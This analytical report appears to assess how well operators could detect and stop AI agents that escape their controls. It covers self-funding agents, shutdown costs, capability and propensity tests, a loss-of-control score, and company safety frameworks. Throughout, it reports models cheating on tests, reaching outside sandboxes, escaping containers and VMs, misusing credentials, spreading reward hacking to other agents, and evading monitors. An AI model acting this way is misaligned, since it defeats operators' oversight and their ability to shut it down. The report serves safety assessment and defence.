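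E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period, and the terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting machines, making payments and repeating failed work. A level 2 agent still depends on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can shut the agent down however much money it has. A level 3 agent can set up copies faster than people remove them, which means the copying rate times the survival time exceeds 1. A level 4 agent can also revise its methods when prices change or platforms block it.

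In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which leading agents completed as few as 2.5 per cent of the jobs. Newer models probably do better. They also cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some models cost about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a nonstop week, which would leave about $32 for other expenses. The earnings and the running cost come from different systems, and an agent might not earn $200 every week, but the figures suggest that a cheap agent would not need to earn much to break even.

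Lacking a legal identity may also become less of an obstacle. Banks want customers to have one, but anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it. Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of services that sell access to models and computing power for cryptocurrency.

An agent doesn't need to break even to escape, though, because it can run on money it didn't earn. It could use a stolen key to spend someone else's credits, as the thief at METR did. An outsider might also pay its bills, perhaps for a share of the profits. An assessor therefore needs to know whose support the system depends on, since operators can withdraw only their own.

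Dependence on physical labour is much harder to remove. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a self-sufficient population of AI systems that could keep growing even if every human died. It would have to repair its equipment, run its power plants, mine quartz and turn it into chips. People still do this work, but that gives an operator very little protection. A rented server can run for a long time without repairs, and power station engineers cannot cut off one unwanted program without cutting off many other customers.

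### When stopping costs too much

Operators who could cut off an agent's accounts may be reluctant to because they would lose its work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In its article on containment, Anthropic argues that more is lost by not deploying agents as they take over the work of a person or a whole team. Eventually, it says, this makes the case for adoption much stronger than the case against, provided that companies can make the products safe.

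The same cost affects the decision to stop. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and C the cost of stopping. An operator who wants to keep the expected loss low should stop the system when

p × H > C, or in other words p > C / H

Suppose that if an agent has a real problem, waiting to stop it would cause $1 million of harm. If an outage costs $10,000, the operator should stop the agent once the chance of a real problem exceeds 1 per cent. If the company later moves all its orders onto the agent, and an outage costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The off-switch is the same, but people now need far more evidence before they use it, and the agent keeps running while they look for it. In practice they may wait longer than the rule suggests, because they can easily see what an outage costs but have to guess the harm from waiting.

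Reliance similarly weakens approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some coding tools let users extend permission to a whole session or longer, so one hurried click covers many later actions.

Many companies may also rely on the same model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index used the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If a provider can't tell which requests come from a runaway agent, it would have to switch off the model for everyone to stop it, which could cause enormous disruption.

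An operator can lower C by keeping another way to do the work, such as staff who can take orders by hand or a second system ready to take over. An assessor could ask when the company last operated for a day without the agent.

### Detecting, deciding and stopping

The time an unauthorised system keeps acting has three parts. The detection time runs from its first unauthorised action until a person recognises the problem. An alert that staff miss, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, does not end this period. The decision time runs from that recognition until someone with the authority orders a stop. The stopping time runs from the order until the last session, job, copy and working credential is gone.

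For the two imaginary agents described earlier, the times might look like this:

| | Nightly database agent | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 9 hours, until the owner starts work | 1 hour |
| Time to decide | 5 minutes | 2 days, because purchasing would halt |
| Time to stop | 1 minute | 3 days, to close accounts and cancel orders and jobs |
| Total | About 9 hours | About 5 days |

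Close supervision helps the purchasing company notice the problem sooner, but the company loses far more time deciding what to do and cleaning up. Better monitoring would save it an hour at most.

The research organisation RAND examined the same stages on a much larger scale. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so a fast shutdown procedure may not make up for slow detection. They recommend agreed escalation protocols, regular exercises, and quick, flexible containment measures.

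*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the incidents of 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

People may also reach the decision faster if they have agreed beforehand on the kind of response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The first kind calls for containment and active measures against the system. For the second, the remaining option is to make society more resilient, which requires investment well in advance.

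Several organisations have rehearsed such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise built around ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also run exercises with AI companies. The second tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

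Exercises like these, in which people talk through a crisis, can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to order a shutdown. Finding a forgotten scheduled job or a cancelled key that still works requires a drill on a running system.

In June 2026, the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest AI, according to a New York Times report described in oracore.dev's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. A provider can withdraw a model from its own servers without searching other people's machines for whatever an agent has left there. The purchasing assistant's owners would miss a 90-minute deadline by almost three days, even if someone else had already made the decision for them.

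## What capability tests say about a deployment

The more skilled an agent is, the more it could do in the days before its owners finish closing its accounts. Developers and outside testers measure these skills with dangerous-capability evaluations, which give a model a task that would be harmful in real life and check whether it succeeds. The results come from a laboratory, so an assessor has to judge how far they apply to a particular deployment.

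### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers start with a task whose outcome a program can check. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" challenge, which the model passes by submitting a hidden string, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Testers give the model tools, a prompt and a limit on time or tokens, then run one or more attempts. The score is usually the share of attempts that pass, or the chance that at least one of several attempts passes.

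In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a widely used set. Every model used the same agent software, which gave it a command line, Python and file access, so differences in score should come from the models. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges.

A low score means little unless the model performed as well as it could. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance with larger budgets, better tools, more suitable prompts or extra training, a process called "elicitation". In one run in *Every Model Cheats*, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages under the standard prompt, and in 13 it never used a tool. The study excluded the run, but a tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the model had no hacking ability.

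High scores can also be misleading. Kouremetis audited all the transcripts and found that 37.1 per cent of the passes under the standard prompt involved cheating. Models looked up published solutions, read the answer from the test's infrastructure or probed information about their container. Without these passes, the average falls to 26.1 per cent.

The 41.5 per cent therefore overstates how well the models solve security puzzles. But some of the cheated passes may be more informative about escapability than the honest ones. Thirteen of the 23 challenges were about cryptography, which an agent may never need to escape its controls. An agent that reads the answer from the test's infrastructure has reached something its operators meant to keep from it.

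### What the test holds fixed

A test has to fix many conditions that vary from one deployment to another.

| Condition | In a typical test | In a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One set of tools, often with simulated services | Whatever accounts, data and networks the operator has connected |
| Run length | A fixed budget | Possibly weeks, with saved notes between sessions |
| Copies | One agent and a few attempts | Possibly thousands of agents that share files and messages |
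| Safeguards | Often off, so that refusals do not hide ability | The developer's filters and the operator's own limits |
| Monitoring | Often a review after the run | Anything from live supervision to none |

The first three differences tend to make a deployment more dangerous than its model's score suggests, and the last two tend to make it less dangerous, but an assessor can't assume that they cancel out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models. Scores from these evaluations show what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

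The number of copies has a particularly large effect. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of completing some task, ten attempts will all fail about 90 per cent of the time, and the testers will probably report that the model can't do it. But if a company runs 500 independent copies and they all try the task, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

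### From the first autonomy tests to current system cards

The earliest tests of whether a model could operate independently came from METR, then called ARC Evals. In 2023 its *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* tested four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to "autonomous replication and adaptation", from searching files for a password to targeted phishing. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. METR warned that the tests couldn't rule out that the next generation of models would be much more capable, and that training the existing models further might already produce more competent agents.

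In 2024 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of "self-proliferation" on its Gemini 1.0 models. The researchers divided long tasks into milestones. They also measured how far the agent was from success by letting a human expert choose among actions it proposed and counting this help in bits. Choosing one action out of eight, for example, supplies three bits. On a simple reading, an agent that needs ten bits of help would make the right choices by luck about once in 1,024 runs. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

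AISI's *RepliBench* followed in 2025, testing the skills needed for replication separately. Developers now publish many such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups its capability tests under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Replication has no category of its own, so a reader interested in escape has to combine the cybersecurity and self-improvement results.

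AI models' cybersecurity capabilities have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every challenge in Cybench, so the benchmark, which Anthropic described as "saturated", can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has broken out of containers, and GPT 5.6-Cyber has broken out of virtual machines.

One of GPT 5.6-Cyber's escapes took about 12 hours, so an agent can now keep working on a difficult task for that long. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs measures a person's working time and the 12 hours is the agent's. Even so, an assessor shouldn't rely on an agent losing track of a long plan.

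It still seems much harder for an agent to survive once people are looking for it than to start running without permission. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes cases nearly as severe as setting up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs without its operators' permission. METR judged that sustaining such a deployment against a high-priority effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed. None of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs.

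### The inability argument

Developers often use capability tests to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do something. For escape, the argument is that if the system must complete a certain step to get out by a given route, and the model can't do that step, then the deployment is safe on that route regardless of the model's goals.

Showing that an agent can't complete a necessary step in an escape route is a good argument for safety because it doesn't depend on trusting the model. But the argument is valid for only one route at a time. Suppose an agent could get out through a flaw in its container, through a cloud account or by persuading an employee. If the agent fails a test of escaping the container, the first route is closed, but the other two remain open. To show that the whole deployment is safe, an operator would need to list every route and find a step in each that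 the agent can't complete.

The second premise is weaker, because a deployment may give the model an ability it lacked in the laboratory. This ability can come from several sources.

Tools are the most common way for a deployment to gain skills its model lacks. A model that can't find software flaws may be deployed by a security team with a scanner that can. In DeepMind's terms, the scanner supplies the missing bits. Another model can also supply them. If a small model can send questions to a stronger one, the assessor should assume that the deployment has the stronger model's skills, at least for requests the stronger model doesn't refuse.

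Copies can also help one another. If one agent runs out of context, as many did in the replication experiments by Air and colleagues, a second might be able to finish the job from the first one's notes. A test of one agent working alone would not measure this.

Finally, a stronger model may replace the one that failed the test. This can happen even if the team that assessed the deployment doesn't choose it, for instance when its software always uses the provider's latest version.

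METR's judgement about rogue deployments also assumes a high-priority effort to shut the agent down. The same agent might last for months at a company where nobody is looking for it. The agent's inability to survive therefore depends partly on the defenders, and an operator can rely on it only if it could make a comparable effort to shut the agent down.

An operator can fix some of these weaknesses by testing the assembled system, with its real tools and several cooperating agents, and by repeating the test whenever a component changes. An agent that fails only at the last step offers little reassurance, so it also helps to check whether the agent still fails after an expert has given it substantial hints. If it does, a new tool or a slightly better model is less likely to enable it to succeed.

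### How often models cross a line unasked

A capability test instructs the model to attempt a task. A propensity test leaves that choice to the model and counts how often it does something it shouldn't, so the results are evidence of how likely the model is to try to escape its controls, not of how easily it could.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a habit known as reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The 20 models it has tested include these:

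| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top may be due to chance, but the gap between 1 and 60 per cent is too large for chance to explain.

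Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. Most of this cheating would not be an escape. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using. Such behavior shows that a model will cut corners, but not whether it would also leave its container to finish a job. Only the boundary cases come close to testing that.

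*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Nobody tells the model to leave the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misused what they found much less often than earlier models did. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the latest models misused credentials or files in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of tests, compared with 25.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

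Siren is almost the reverse of SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can get out when told to. Siren doesn't perfectly separate willingness from ability, because a weak model might stay inside simply by failing to notice the gap. Its scenarios are also deliberately tempting, so an operator can't assume that the rate of a fifth to a third applies to daily work.

For a deployment grade, the rate of reaching outside the sandbox matters more than the rate of misuse. Even if a model leaves its sandbox only to fetch a useful file, the sandbox has failed to contain it. A low misuse rate reflects the model's good behavior, and an operator would lose that protection by switching to a worse-behaved model.

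### What changes the rates

Instructions can greatly affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis repeated his 23 challenges with a plain request not to cheat, and then with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. With the strictest prompt, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and in four cases a prompt increased cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is more worrying for anyone relying on a container.

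O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules and giving the model a way to report weaknesses. With the largest reduction, a model that had reached outside in a quarter of cases would still do so in 1 per cent. At that rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one breach in 300 similarly tempting jobs. The measures take little effort and are worth using, but they only make attempts less likely and do not fix the weakness in the sandbox.

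An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

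These experiments tested cheating on tasks, and nobody has shown that escape attempts spread in the same way. But the experiments do show that a propensity rate measured on single agents can be far too low for a deployment where agents read one another's work. The operator controls whether agents can do this, so an assessor should record whether they share a workspace and whether anyone removes rejected work from it.

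Rates also vary greatly between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. AISI found much lower rates in its cybersecurity tests, where it counted any action that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, gives a range of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some of the violations were attempts to get round the sandbox's network limits.

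AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that reviewed the transcripts may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that its counts show what its detection tool found and aren't absolute claims about any model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also warns the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect.

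A model's awareness of being tested can make a measured rate too low or too high. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in deployment, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may take more risks. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access when it was connected to real systems. A model may also use its suspicion to cheat, as Opus 4.6 did when it worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them.

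There is no standard way to correct test results for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, sensibly measure that awareness separately. They put a model in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether it sabotages safety research, and they also test whether it can tell such an evaluation from real use. If it can, the absence of sabotage in the evaluation is weaker evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

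### A combined score for loss of control

Since capability and propensity both matter, researchers have tried to combine them. The most developed attempt is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act and weak control, and they multiply three factors:

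LoC score = M × C × E

M, misaligned motive, covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI and sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). C, harm-enabling capability, covers autonomy, cyber ability and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. E, monitoring evasion, covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage. The researchers measure these 13 aspects with 29 sets of tasks.

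Thirteen models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Each score is the product of three factors, not a probability, so it can be low even when every factor is fairly high. For example, three factors of 0.55 multiply to 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved the harmful objective and the monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it when reviewing the transcript. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate and 0.57 with the failure rates of individual models in individual scenarios. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the averages and 32 per cent in single scenarios.

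This result is promising for a score made from inexpensive tests, but the sample is small, with only 13 models, five of them from the same Qwen family. By the standard formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

A more serious doubt is that some of the scenarios give the agent a reason to misbehave. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to hide a copy of an attack program before deleting the original. An agent that obeys has followed a harmful order but has not formed a harmful plan itself. The score may therefore predict whether an agent will obey harmful instructions better than it predicts whether the agent will escape unprompted.

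The score describes a model, so it cannot reflect changes to the monitor. Huang and colleagues' experiments show why this matters. They kept the model the same but told the monitor which kinds of evasion Qwen3.5-27B was prone to. The monitor's average failure rate fell from 32 to 30 per cent. It fell from 48 to 37 per cent in scenarios where agents compete for resources, and by five points in scenarios where agents cooperate to get round restrictions. Given the small change in the average, it must have risen in the remaining scenarios.

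Qwen models scored 18 to 33 per cent higher on misaligned motive when they reasoned at length before answering than when they did not. Operators can often switch this reasoning on or off, so even a model's score should be reported with the settings used in the test.

The score also doesn't fit neatly into a calculation of escape risk. It combines the model's inclination to act with its ability to succeed, so an assessor who multiplied it by a measure of escapability would count ability twice. The separate factors are more useful, because motive could inform an estimate of how often a model will try to escape, and the autonomy and cyber results could set the level of skill that a deployment grade assumes. Weapons knowledge, which makes up a third of the capability factor, has little to do with getting out of a container.

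The model's LoC score would not change if an operator disconnected the agent from the network, revoked its keys and installed a better monitor.

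## Risk levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also grade their own models, and they use some of these grades to decide whether to sell a model. A company sets out its scheme in a safety framework, which describes the abilities it would consider dangerous and what it plans to do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

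### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, is the closest that any of the three companies comes to grading a deployment. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

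Reliance and access depend on where a model is deployed, so the same model could meet this threshold inside Anthropic but not in a customer's chat window. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use internally, because those systems could influence the training of their successors and tamper with evidence about their own safety.

Anthropic judges whether the threshold has been met and explains its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The policy sets no particular test for the threshold and gives no measure of "extensive" access. The report must cover any internal model that does large-scale research without supervision.

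Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, with confidence levels stated in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects them in every setting. If they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It expects more danger from internal use than from customers' use. The report describes the company's internal monitoring, sandboxing and protection of model weights, so containment counts towards its assessment. But the assessment covers broad routes to harm and does not grade individual deployments.

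Public information about a company's safeguards can be out of date. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. If a team loosened a sandbox just after one report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it for six months or more.

The fourth threshold is for automated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Because progress multiplies, doubling the pace squares a year's gain. If a normal year multiplies some measure of progress by g, a year at r times the normal pace multiplies it by

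gʳ

In Anthropic's example g is 9, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

The company has been very close to this threshold. In August it put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

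On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both can be true. The pace of the company's research as a whole can meet the threshold, so the threshold is even less informative about a particular deployment than a grade for a model would be.

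Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments and outside review of its reports. The plan most relevant to escapability is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, meaning "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This could help detect an unauthorised agent sooner. The plan does not specifically require the company to narrow an agent's network access or permissions.

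Anthropic recommends tighter internal restrictions for the whole industry, but it says it cannot commit to following its recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Earlier versions of its framework committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors can make a strong case for safety. The argument about competitors is reasonable when applied to stopping development of a model, but much weaker when applied to a badly scoped key or an open network connection, which a company can fix without falling behind.

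### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create unprecedented routes to such harm.

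| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, shown for example by months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

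OpenAI runs automated tests and studies the results more deeply where necessary. An internal safety group then advises on whether a model has reached a given risk level. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The framework also covers misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the framework was published, calls this a great improvement on the previous version, which had a single sentence on alignment. But it considers the proposed safeguards inadequate and objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers them. That trigger makes some sense, since a model that can break into well-defended systems can probably break out of them too. However, it would miss an agent that is mediocre at hacking but already has the key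 to a cloud account.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It includes risk tiers for loss of control, which is not one of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's older framework. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, is also based on models' capabilities. It identifies the levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. In the previous version, from September 2025, the cyber level concerned how much a model would help attackers, and the research levels concerned whether a model could substantially accelerate AI development or fully automate a research team's work.

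That version had two levels for misalignment. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out a serious loss of human control. It reached the second if this was still true when Google monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. These levels are useful for grading deployments because they relate what a model can do to how closely it is monitored.

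*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that version 3.1 merges misalignment with AI research. The merger makes sense because a model that does AI research inside a company is also likely to have valuable access there. The analysis describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its continued reliance on Google's own judgement.

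### Why replication lost its place

All three companies once gave autonomous replication a more prominent role. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted further tests and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require the stronger safeguards. The checkpoint is not among the four thresholds in the current policy.

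OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", which included surviving and replicating without human help. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics that have no High or Critical level. Google's first framework, summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, had a separate domain for autonomy, which Google dropped in its next version.

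The companies have a fair argument for basing a threshold on automated research rather than self-replication. The ability to copy files and rent a server may be harmless in a model that has no inclination to use it, and a model that can automate AI research is dangerous in many more ways. Yet the RepliBench results show that the measured ability to replicate rose steeply over the same period. A threshold for automated research would also miss cheap models that can replicate, such as the open model that copied itself across four countries in the experiments by Air and colleagues, which is far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

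| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company grades | The system and its setting for misalignment, and possibly the pace of research for automation | The model | The model, with some attention to monitoring |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | High cyber ability triggers safeguards against misalignment | Reviews of large-scale internal use at the research levels |
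| Network access | Sandboxing appears in the Risk Report, not in the thresholds | Not in the levels | Not in the levels |
| Credentials | "Extensive access to sensitive assets" | Not in the levels | Not in the levels |
| Persistence | Not in the thresholds | Not in the levels | Not in the levels |
| Replication | Trigger until 2024 | Research topic without a level | Separate domain in 2024 only |
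| Human dependence | How heavily people rely on the system | Not in the levels | Whether the model can evade oversight |

The Google column follows the wording of the September 2025 levels, which version 3.1 reorganised.

The gaps in the table are partly deliberate. When a company releases a model, it can't know how every customer will connect it, so it is sensible to base the release decision on a grade for the model. This justification doesn't apply to agents the company runs itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can look up the permissions of every such agent, and these agents often use models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

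### The comparison with biosafety

Anthropic borrowed its original grading scheme from biology. Its "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The US government's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, sets out four:

| Level | Typical work | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | An open bench, a sink and standard good practice |
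| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, with safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
| 3 | Growing tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone or building, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply |

A biosafety level describes a laboratory's working practices, equipment and building. Biologists grade the organism separately, by "risk group". The two usually correspond, but knowing the organism isn't enough to judge whether a laboratory is safe, because the level it needs also depends on the work. For example, level 2 may be enough for handling some patient samples that could contain tuberculosis bacteria, but growing the bacteria in quantity requires level 3.

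Anthropic's first policy blurred this distinction, because "ASL-3" could refer to a dangerous model or to the safeguards around it. In 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards and introduced separate thresholds for capabilities, which brought the scheme closer to the biological one. But ASL-3's security standard protected the weights from theft, and its deployment standard mostly addressed misuse by users. Neither was primarily meant to prevent the model from escaping its controls.

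The comparison also fails in other ways. A capable agent may study its controls and look for weaknesses, which bacteria can't do. An operator can replace a model with a stronger one in a minute, but an organism's risk group seldom changes that quickly. Most importantly, customers buy agents to act on outside systems, while a laboratory has no reason to let its samples out. A deployment grade can copy the practice of grading organism and laboratory separately without assuming that complete containment is the ideal.

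Anthropic has now largely given up fixed levels for future models. It still uses ASLs to describe current safeguards, but found that a list of controls written in advance was too rigid, and prefers to ask developers for a convincing safety argument. Biologists made a similar change in 2020, when the World Health Organization's laboratory manual replaced a strict match between organisms and levels with a risk assessment of the particular work. The drawback for AI is that companies' arguments are hard to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and would like outside bodies to judge the arguments.

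### RAND's security levels and the intruder inside

A common scale already exists for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
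| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for the industry when models can automate research or replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. Version 3.1 of Google's framework applies a "2+" standard to misuse risks, which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded groups.

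The scale defines its grades well because each level specifies an opponent, so a company can test its claim to a level by hiring a team with similar skills. However, AI makes an opponent's budget a poor guide to its strength. Some agents cost about a dollar an hour to run, so $1,000 would pay for around 1,000 hours of work, far more than the several days an amateur would spend.

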